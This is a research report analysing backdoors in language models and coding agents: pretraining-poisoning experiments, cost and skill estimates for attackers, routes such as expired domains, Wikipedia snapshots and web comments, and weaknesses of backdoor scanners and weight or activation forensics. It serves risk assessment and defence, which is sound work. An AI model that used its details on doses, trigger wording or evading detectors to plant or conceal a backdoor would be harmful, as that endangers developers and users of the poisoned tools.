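*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the closest experiment to a poisoned coding assistant. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each model to turn requests into terminal commands, with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct commands. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent issue one fixed command, which would download and run an attacker-controlled script.

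About 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. In one version, the trigger was a rare string in text that the agent reads, such as a log or a message, and in the other it was any file path containing a particular company's name. The table gives the results after all three stages of clean training, averaged over three runs. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and reported both the share of answers that contained the command and the share of prompts for which at least one answer did.

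| Model size | File path: single answers | File path: at least one in 32 | Rare string: single answers | Rare string: at least one in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92% is for 32 attempts. The figure for single answers, 51%, is the attack success rate in the sense used for the other experiments. An attacker who can wait for many uses may care more about the 92% figure, but a company assessing a single action by the agent should use the 51% figure. Results also varied widely between runs, with the 32-attempt figure ranging from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger.

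Part of the difference in results between the triggers may come from the tasks, which also differed. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up. The published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response, and the backdoor mainly has to supply the attacker's address. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded download and setup tasks, so the agent had to abandon an unrelated job, which is a much harder test.

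The controls show that the poison caused the behavior. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 terminal tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string tasks when the string was removed. The paper describes no matching test for the file-path trigger, such as setup requests whose paths name a different company, so the false trigger rate on the most similar inputs is unknown.

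The wording of the documents mattered more than anything else the team varied. Some documents showed a conversation in which an assistant gave the command, while others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's 32-attempt figure was 3.2% after training on conversations and 92.7% after training on statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites a learned pattern of conversation more easily than a learned belief.

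They also tried smaller doses, but only with the rare string and in single runs. At 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably made a model three times the size produce gibberish. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a dose that reliably caused gibberish before post-training rarely produced a simple command after it.

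### Reinforcement learning and model size

In the command-line experiment, reinforcement learning left the file-path backdoor nearly unchanged in the largest model and weakened it slightly in most of the others. The training used only 200 short tasks, and the resulting agents performed poorly. The largest poisoned agent matched the reference command exactly in 11.5% of tests, about the same as its clean counterpart. Commercial coding agents are trained for far longer on tasks with many steps, and the experiment does not show whether the backdoor would survive that training.

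*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies that question in agents that do multi-step software engineering, where the planted behavior is a malicious tool call. It distinguishes reinforcement learning that rewards finishing a task from the kind used in *Sleeper Agents*, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The difference could matter because a reward for working code does not penalize a harmful extra action if the task still succeeds, while a judge of harmlessness might penalize the action if it ever appeared.

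Larger models were easier to poison in every configuration of the command-line experiment, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They used poisoned text to make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favor one company over a competitor. At a dose of 0.1%, the bias before chat training was between 18 and 21 percentage points at all sizes. After supervised fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Plain text without conversation markers had no lasting effect at the largest size, although plain statements were the stronger kind of poison in the command-line agents.

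The results probably differ because the company preference had no trigger. It affected the model's ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes, whereas a triggered command does not appear while the model trains on clean examples. If so, the results for triggered behavior are the better guide to coding backdoors. But they cover only three small model sizes, and the prediction for production models extends the trend well beyond 4 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter models from 2025 still appear to be the largest trained from scratch on poisoned data in a published experiment.

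### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have used poisoned pretraining documents to give a finished coding assistant a backdoor that makes it write vulnerable code. Hu and colleagues came closest, and they list this case as future work. Their agent reproduces one memorized command, whereas an assistant backdoored to write vulnerable code would have to compose a different flaw for each program. Nobody has shown that pretraining can teach a model to do this in a way that survives later training.

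These studies also pretrained general language models, not code models. A corpus that is 70% code would contain far more secure code to compete with the poison, but also far more ordinary vulnerabilities. Many developers now train on selected, higher-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. The four pretraining studies are also not fully independent, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on all of them except the one by Graf and colleagues.

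Graf and colleagues also simulated how a developer's data preparation would affect poisoned documents, which the other three studies did not do. Some developers now have a language model rewrite their data to improve it. In the simulation, this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish documents, but about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. Gibberish poison, the kind behind the best-known result in this field, might therefore never reach a model whose developer rewrites its data, but poison written as ordinary prose could.

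## Cost and skill estimates for three kinds of actor

The estimates in this section use GPU rental prices to compare BadSeek's half hour of training, AISLE's $30 and a full pretraining run. They are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Unless labor is mentioned, they cover GPU time for one successful run and exclude staff, storage and abandoned attempts.

### What an hour on a GPU costs

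Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs from $0.59/hr* lists the A6000, the workstation card used to train BadSeek, at $0.33 or $0.59 an hour, depending on the class of service. The H100, a data-center GPU common in pretraining, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud provider Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The estimates below use the full range of H100 prices, $2.74 to $4.50.

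Sources disagree about the trend in H100 rental prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing a 35% rise over the year, but the index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* barely moved between January and March 2026. That index was $6.62 in the second half of 2023, when the work priced here would have cost about twice as much. A twofold error in rental prices would not change any of the comparisons between actors.

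### BadSeek's 30 cents and AISLE's $30

Renting an A6000 for half an hour costs 17 to 30 cents. Someone who already owned the card, which sells for well over $4,000 new, would pay only for about 0.15 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

AISLE's $30 is at least 100 times BadSeek's cost, but most of that gap probably isn't due to the method. Mada does not name the GPU. If it was an H100, $30 would have bought 7 to 11 hours, and the longest of the five runs took "a few hours", so the $30 probably covers several runs. On an H100, the 14-minute run on Granite, which is close to BadSeek in size, would have cost between 64 cents and $1.05. By that comparison, LoRA cost two to six times as much as single-layer training, and both cost about a dollar or less.

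Labor costs far more than GPU rental. Shankar's project took a weekend. If that meant 16 hours at $100 an hour, the time was worth $1,600, more than 5,000 times the rental. Mada suggests that one person could do the same to leading models "in an afternoon". If an afternoon is four hours, that leaves less than six seconds for each of the 2,500 examples, so either the estimate excludes making the dataset, or a script or language model produced most of it.

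### Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model

A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a training run at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how its weights should change. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or 2 × 10²², operations.

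Assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one H100 would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost $39,000 to $63,000. A cluster of 256 H100s would finish in a little over two days.

A run by Graf and colleagues supports the assumed speed. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 40 tokens per parameter in roughly nine hours on four H100 machines. If each machine held the usual eight GPUs, the run averaged 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU. A less efficient team might reach half that speed and pay twice as much.

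The table applies the formula to other runs. The token count in the fourth row is that of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Pretraining run | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 52 billion tokens | 290 | $800–$1,300 |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1,700 | $4,600–$7,500 |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 14,000 | $39,000–$63,000 |
| 7 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens | 160,000 | $440,000–$720,000 |
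| All 72 models in the 250-document study | 175,000 | $480,000–$790,000 |

The second row is about the size of the largest command-line agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned, before its later training. The last row helps explain why few teams have tested pretraining poisoning, and why even Souly and colleagues, who had access to national supercomputers, did not use full runs in their later tests.

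### The added price of the poison

For a developer who was already going to train the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents account for 6 to 10 cents of the training bill. If a coding backdoor instead required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, the proportion used in the command-line experiment, the poisoned data would account for $39 to $63. In either case, the added computing cost is close to zero.

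Pretraining a model only to plant a backdoor makes little economic sense. The attacker would have to pay for the entire training run and then persuade people to use the model. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would attract few programmers in 2026, since Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on about 20 times as much text and code. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that much data would cost around half a million dollars. A republisher can start from a model people already want and spend about as much as Mada did.

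A republisher can also resume pretraining on a finished model. Souly and colleagues continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia for 300 batches with poisoned documents mixed in. A Pythia batch holds about 2 million tokens, so the run took around 18 H100-hours, or $50 to $80. It planted a language-switching backdoor, which is simpler than anything a coding attack would need. Even so, the price suggests that planting a backdoor through documents need not cost much more than planting one through example answers, if someone else has already paid for the pretraining.

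### Who benefits from a constant document count

The number of documents a backdoor needs, whether 250 or 250,000, matters little to a publisher who controls the corpus. The larger number would add less than $110 to the cost of the 13-billion-parameter run, and a script could produce the files. The publisher's practical limits are the quality of the finished model and the chance that a colleague notices the poisoning.

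The difference is enormous for an outsider, who has to get every document into a corpus that somebody else assembles. Poisoning 0.1% of Qwen2.5-Coder's corpus would take about 3.3 million documents of the length used in the 250-document study, or 13,000 times as many. This is why the near-constant count attracted so much attention, and why it is little help in judging the risk from a dishonest publisher. The difference also matters to an insider, who might slip a few hundred files past colleagues but not a few million.

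### Buying a share of a dataset in 2023

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could poison a dataset collected from the web. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Carlini and colleagues' first method exploited expired domain names. Some large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains that were for sale. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. The buyer could not change the captions, so the method offered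 less control than many laboratory attacks assume.

The second method targeted the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that training sets often use. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit would stay in the snapshot. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

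These figures are historical. Six of the ten image datasets have since adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. Each entry in those datasets now comes with a checksum of the original image, so a replacement from a new domain owner fails the check. The researchers also notified Wikipedia about the snapshot problem. The expired-domain prices were for images, so they do not estimate the cost of placing code.

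Wikipedia's share of training data has shrunk to 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the dataset, according to Graf and colleagues. In 2023, researchers measured poison as a percentage of training data, which would make Wikipedia a minor target. It would still be a useful target if an attack needs a fixed count of 250 documents, because 6.5% of Wikipedia's millions of articles is far more than that.

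### From a web comment to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated what happens to text that an outsider posts on ordinary web pages, where the outsider controls neither the site nor the crawl. They looked for comment sections in about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. They then replaced existing comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages and ran those copies through the tools that built Dolma 3. In 71.9% of cases, the comment survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed all the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives

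0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of pages. At that rate, an outsider would have to consider about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

That range overstates the number of comments needed. The 3.4% in the calculation is the chance that a page has a comment section, which an outsider can check before posting. On pages with one, a comment has about a 4% chance of inclusion, so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 comments. A person writing one a minute could finish in about 105 hours.

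Other parts of the estimate are probably too favorable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so the 3.4% doesn't account for moderators, login requirements or spam filters. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match that study, and would have to post more than 200,000 to get them. Nobody has shown whether the number of documents or the amount of text is the right measure for comments this short.

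This route is also poorly suited to a coding backdoor, because comments enter the web text, which was only a small part of Qwen2.5-Coder's training data. There appears to be no comparable estimate for public code repositories, which model developers filter differently and from which they remove many duplicate files.

Some other routes fail completely. Graf and colleagues considered buying online advertisements, which would also put an attacker's text on someone else's page. But Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load, so the text never reaches the archive.

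### What the experimenters had to know

Shankar needed the most technical knowledge of the single practitioners, largely because of self-imposed constraints. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* lists three, meant to make the demonstration more convincing: the modified model had to run with unchanged software, the training could not use examples of backdoored output, and nearly all the weights had to stay the same. These constraints made the custom training procedure necessary. A republisher willing to train on backdoored examples and change more of the weights could have used standard fine-tuning software.

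Mada used that kind of software and reports needing no special access, knowledge of model internals or unusual tools. The part that took skill was building the dataset, especially choosing the clean examples that kept the trigger narrow. Choosing these requires knowledge of the target software and some experience with how models generalize, but not a research background. Many working programmers could probably learn enough in a few weeks.

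Pretraining a model requires much more, including a data pipeline and the ability to keep hundreds of GPUs working together for days. But a developer already has staff with those skills and already pays for the run. The only extra work is writing the poisoned documents. This was trivial for gibberish, but for vulnerable code the developer would first have to find out which documents work.

An outsider needs little skill to post text. Carlini and colleagues assumed a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary". Predicting the result is much harder, because it depends on the style of the documents and on the developer's later training. To predict it, an outsider would have to pretrain test models, which takes a developer's skills.

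Automated weight editing could eventually remove the need for specialist knowledge, but so far it has done so only for small models with simple tasks. Only one of the five language-model editors that Wang and colleagues tested could backdoor their small news-sorting model. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples also reached 100% on that model and would fit on a good consumer graphics card, so the model was already easy to backdoor without the editor. There is not yet enough evidence to assume that automated editing reduces the skill needed to backdoor a code model of useful size.

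### The three actors compared

The table gives the lowest reported or estimated cost for each actor. A developer can also use either of the republisher's routes at the same cost. The weight-editing figures come from experiments on labels and refusals, not code.

| Actor and route | Added compute | Data | Skill | Access | A failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republisher, weight editing | Minutes on one GPU, under $1 | About 10–15 examples | Specialist, or able to adapt published code | Downloaded weights | Minutes, under $1 |
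| Republisher, single-layer training or fine-tuning | $0.17–$30 | Under 100 prompts to 2,500 examples | Ordinary fine-tuning and careful choice of examples | Downloaded weights | Hours, up to about $30 |
| Developer, poisoned pretraining | $0.06–$63, on top of a $39,000–$63,000 run | 250 documents for gibberish, unknown for vulnerable code | Existing training staff, plus untested research for code | The corpus, in spite of colleagues and logs | Little extra money, but the result comes after the run |
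| Outsider, poisoned pretraining | None for the run | About 6,300 posted comments for 250 inclusions, possibly many more | Low to post, high to predict the effect | Public websites | Months, often with no sign of what went wrong |

A republisher can repeat a failed fine-tune the same day. If only one run in ten worked and each cost $30, the expected cost until the first success would be $300. Testing the model takes minutes, so the republisher could also learn from each failure and correct the next dataset.

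A coding backdoor, unlike one that produces gibberish, is hard to measure before fine-tuning, so a developer who planted one in the corpus might not discover that it had failed until weeks after the run began. The money spent on the run would not be lost, since the model would still be a usable product, and the developer could add the backdoor by fine-tuning for a few dollars. It is therefore hard to see why a developer would rely on pretraining unless the poisoned documents offered some other advantage, such as being easier to explain as an accident.

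Anyone who paid for pretraining only to plant the backdoor would bear the full training cost of every attempt. If one attempt in four succeeded, a successful backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model would cost an expected $160,000 to $250,000.

The outsider risks the least money but learns the least from a failed attempt. If a released model shows no backdoor, the outsider can't tell which step failed and has to wait for another model to try again. A rehearsal on a 1.3-billion-parameter model would cost $800 to $1,300 for each pretraining run, but the result might not hold for a larger model, because experiments have given conflicting results on whether poison has more or less effect as models grow.

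## What detection experiments and theory say about traces

A backdoor is worth less to an attacker if an examiner can find it, and the chance of finding it depends largely on what the examiner can access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine its weights. Someone checking a republished model can often download the clean base model too. The developer's staff, or an auditor they give access to, may also have the training data and the records of the training run.

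### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

An examiner who has only the weights can use a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 and that *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains. It needs no further training and no list of suspected triggers, but it depends on the model having memorized some of the examples used to train the backdoor into it.

The scanner starts by trying to make the model repeat those examples. Chat software puts fixed markers around each message, and the scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 of these outputs, varying how randomly the model chooses words. In a test on 12 backdoored models, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

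Next, the scanner searches for strings that recur in the outputs. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

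L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger in a backdoored model, because the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and get little attention from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of what the model writes next, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. D, the divergence term, measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt, and it falls when the candidate changes the answer. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger.

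The scanner runs a final behavioral test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed output, it checks whether a candidate makes the model give much the same answer to 24 unrelated questions. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for known types of vulnerability. The scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

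Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 45 models they had backdoored themselves and two from Hugging Face, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed hostile sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

### Forty-one models with one trigger

All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and target sentence, but they differed in size, developer, fine-tuning method and random starting point. The six insecure-code models also shared a trigger, the statement of the year from *Sleeper Agents*, and came from two base models trained three times each. The results are good evidence that the scanner works across different models, but much weaker evidence of how well it would detect different backdoors.

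The training data also made memorization more likely. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples for the fixed-output backdoor contained the trigger, as did half of the about 7,000 for insecure code. The proportion was similar in the AISLE experiment, where about a third of Mada's examples contained the marker. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, only 20 of 300,000 examples were poisoned, so a model might memorize much less of them.

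The false alarm rate is uncertain because the test included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 5% false alarm rate would burden a public hub, since scanning 10,000 clean uploads would flag about 500.

The models with insecure-code backdoors wrote vulnerable code for 88% to 92% of prompts when the trigger was present, and most of them did so for 10% to 15% when it was absent. The paper lists one model's rate without the trigger as 85.8%, but this is probably a misprint for 8.58%, because the scanner flagged that model and no candidate could have doubled a rate of 85.8%.

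The scanner did not always recover the exact trigger in the models it flagged. In one insecure-code model, it found a fragment of program text that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Such a fragment is useful to an examiner who only needs to decide whether to reject the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

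The scanner depends partly on knowing what kind of behavior is hidden, although it is claimed to need no such knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to entropy when looking for fixed outputs and to attention when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. An examiner could run both versions, but detecting a backdoor that leaked passwords through a coding agent would require a third test of behavior.

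### Backdoors outside the scanner's tests

Every model in the study learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning with a fixed trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test weight edits, single-layer training, poisoned pretraining documents or triggers that depend on context. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models.

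The scanner may work poorly on each of the three untested routes. BadSeek never trained on examples of backdoored output, so it has none to repeat. A weight edit computes its change from a handful of examples instead of training on them repeatedly, so the model may not memorize them. With pretraining poison, the prompt that starts the scan may be less effective. It works partly because it matches the text just before each poisoned example in fine-tuning, and ordinary pretraining documents don't begin with chat markers. These are inferences from the method, and the scanner's detection rates on all three routes are unknown.

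Context triggers have had one small test. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memorization step on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples. Mada's kernel models might be easier cases, because the same marker line appeared in 802 training examples. A scan could return that line or part of a kernel file path, and either would be a strong clue, though not the whole trigger.

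### Looking for the trigger when the aim is known

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that an examiner has to know what the attacker wanted. Ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviors. For example, a request to answer in Spanish changes the output much as a trigger would, so a search for any input that changes a model's behavior would return many false positives. The scanner's results count against the strongest form of this claim, because it found triggers without a description of the target. But its final test looked for particular kinds of behavior, so it still required some idea of what the attacker might want.

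Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers, knowing the attack's aim. Their post focuses on models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with backdoors that switched off refusals or changed the tone of answers. The team first tried adding individual tokens to harmful prompts, using a prepared list and 12,000 random entries from each model's vocabulary. In most models, the planted trigger was among the most effective tokens. But many other tokens also worked, and in one 4-billion-parameter model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

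They also used a method that follows the model's gradients to build an effective trigger. It produced text that made the models comply with harmful requests but never found the planted trigger. A variant that took account of the model's internal refusal direction did no better. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The post does not report how often this method wrongly flags a token in a clean model.

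The team had more success noticing that something was wrong. Backdoored models were more vulnerable to ordinary attempts to bypass their refusals, and their scores on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues consider these backdoors unrealistically crude, because a company that tested such a model properly might never deploy it. A careful publisher of a backdoored model could test for the same side effects before release, so their absence would be weak evidence that a model is clean.

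### Probes that need the trigger to appear

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some worked even though they were trained on general contrasting pairs of prompts that did not contain the trigger. The master's student could not reproduce this result on a 3-billion-parameter model.

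Even with a near-perfect probe, an examiner can't tell whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor if none of the test prompts activates it. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, where a real trigger may eventually appear. According to the same paper, the signal may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a known trigger. The researchers broke down the hidden states into separate features and could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly from some of them. But the features that recognized the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. An examiner could therefore find and disable the part of a model that responds to a trigger without removing the behavior.

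### Edits that stand out in the weights

A direct edit may leave a trace that an examiner could find in the weights without having the original weights for comparison. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from the largest contribution to the smallest. ROME adds one rank-one matrix to a weight matrix, so a strong edit could appear among the largest terms.

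In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with edits that each changed a single fact. In GPT-2 XL, the largest term had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit, where 1 means the same direction. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, because the edit was spread over several terms.

They then removed the largest terms and checked whether the original answer came back. At the best setting for each model, it came back for 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. The false answer survived in about a quarter of the Qwen tests. The Qwen result is the weakest, and it is the most relevant to code models because Qwen2.5-7B belongs to the same family as BadSeek's base model.

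The same procedure can help show whether a model was edited. When Youssef and colleagues removed different numbers of terms, the edited models' continuations of unrelated text changed more often than those of the unedited models. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations after an edit and 1.37 without one. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8B, which averaged 1.84 after an edit and 1.36 without one. These averages suggest a usable signal but don't give a detection rate for individual models.

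Youssef and colleagues also trained models to predict the new answer from an edited matrix, with 91% to 99% accuracy on ROME edits. But the training used 600 edited copies of a matrix from the clean model, and an examiner who had that model could instead subtract its weights from the suspect model's.

None of these tests involved a backdoor with a trigger. BadEdit writes changes for many examples at once, and SteerEdit changes the model's tendency to refuse rather than a single answer. Youssef and colleagues report that reversal also works for several other methods, including one with a null-space constraint like SteerEdit's, so some of the trace may carry over to backdoor edits. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that trained detectors accurately recognized edits made by familiar methods, but each had to be trained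 for a specific method and did not generalize well to new ones.

### Subtracting a clean base model

An examiner who has the base model can see an edit exactly by subtracting the original matrix from the edited one. In the two-by-two case used earlier to explain ROME, the difference has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which are both multiples of (1, 0), the key the editor chose.

In a real model, each row of the difference would be a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the examiner could estimate C from ordinary text to recover the direction of the key k. The key is a list of thousands of numbers describing a state inside the model. Subtraction locates the change precisely, but to learn its purpose the examiner still has to find text that produces this state, then work out what the rest of the model does with the new output.

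How the modified weights differ from the originals gives some indication of the method. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix. A merged LoRA adds a low-rank matrix to every weight matrix it was trained on. BadSeek changes only the first layer, while full fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the weights. Rounding can obscure these patterns when the publisher stores the weights at lower precision.

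None of these patterns proves bad intent, because honest republishers use the same methods, but they can contradict the publisher's account. If a model card describes broad training on new code but only one layer has changed, the examiner has good reason to ask why. Finding the trigger from the weights alone remains difficult, as Khilar's comparisons with ordinary fine-tunes showed.

An examiner can make this comparison for a republished model. Shankar pointed out that it isn't possible when the original developer released only backdoored weights. Developers often publish both a pretrained and a chat version, but subtracting one from the other leaves all the changes from chat training and cancels out any backdoor that both versions got from pretraining. A developer who kept intermediate versions could look for the point where the behavior first appeared, but an outside examiner usually can't.

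### Comparing hidden states

An examiner who has the base model can also compare its internal activations with those of the examined model on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had been fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a secret word for a guessing game.

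They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it wrote. Both methods often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, the model trained on baking filled its answers with recipes.

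Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what the model had learned. The agent, which could also ask the models up to five questions, identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39%, even with 50 questions. Identifying details was harder. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

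The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. When all the training examples share a subject, the model can reduce its loss by leaning towards that subject even on unrelated text. When the narrow data was mixed with an equal amount of general text, the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. A backdoor's training set also contains ordinary examples, to keep the trigger narrow, and these may weaken the trace too.

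None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor. Every example in Mada's training set was about program repair, and only a third contained the marker. The average difference might therefore reveal only the training on code repair, which an honest publisher would have announced anyway, and not that kernel files get an extra line.

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method for hidden conditions of this kind. They start with a clean public model and train a copy of it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the general differences between the two models but not the hidden behavior, because few or none of those prompts come near the trigger. The examiner then gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt x by how far their hidden states still disagree:

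s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x)))

The sum runs over the model's layers, and the cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction.

In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a backdoor that made it quote a Harry Potter villain whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. The researchers compared 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. The Harry Potter group ranked first, although prompts that only mention the series do not activate the backdoor. An examiner could use this kind of result to guess the trigger without having typed it.

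The method also separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones in seven other backdoored models, three with context triggers and four made by other teams. But an examiner who doesn't know the trigger relies on related prompts ranking highly to find it. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, it has no related subject, so a general set of prompts would probably not lead the examiner to it. The choice of prompts also helped the Harry Potter result, because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to their triggers.

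When the researchers trained the model so that this comparison would miss the Harry Potter backdoor, the backdoor worked on less than half of triggered prompts. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it. All the tested models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none had a coding backdoor like Mada's. Each examination costs about as much as a short fine-tune.

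The clean model can come from the same family as the suspect without being its direct ancestor, as it did in some tests. This could help when the original developer released only backdoored weights. But the comparison then also picks up ordinary differences between the two models' training, which Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to separate from tampering. They also say that comparing a pretrained model with its chat version cannot show whether someone installed a behavior deliberately.

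### Searching the training data

Poisoned documents stay in a corpus unless someone removes them, so a developer who suspects a particular string can search for it and see where the documents containing it came from. A scanner can supply a short list of suspicious strings to search for, but it can't show how they entered the model. Several hundred documents from one account that all contain the same rare string are far stronger evidence of an attack than a low attention score.

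Without a string to look for, the search is much harder. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens. A filter that measures how predictable text is could flag documents that end in random tokens, but it would be less likely to flag the plain technical statements that worked best on Hu and colleagues' command-line agents. A poisoned file of vulnerable code may look like an honest mistake, and any large code corpus contains many of those. It is not known how often an auditor would find a few hundred such files in a full pretraining corpus.

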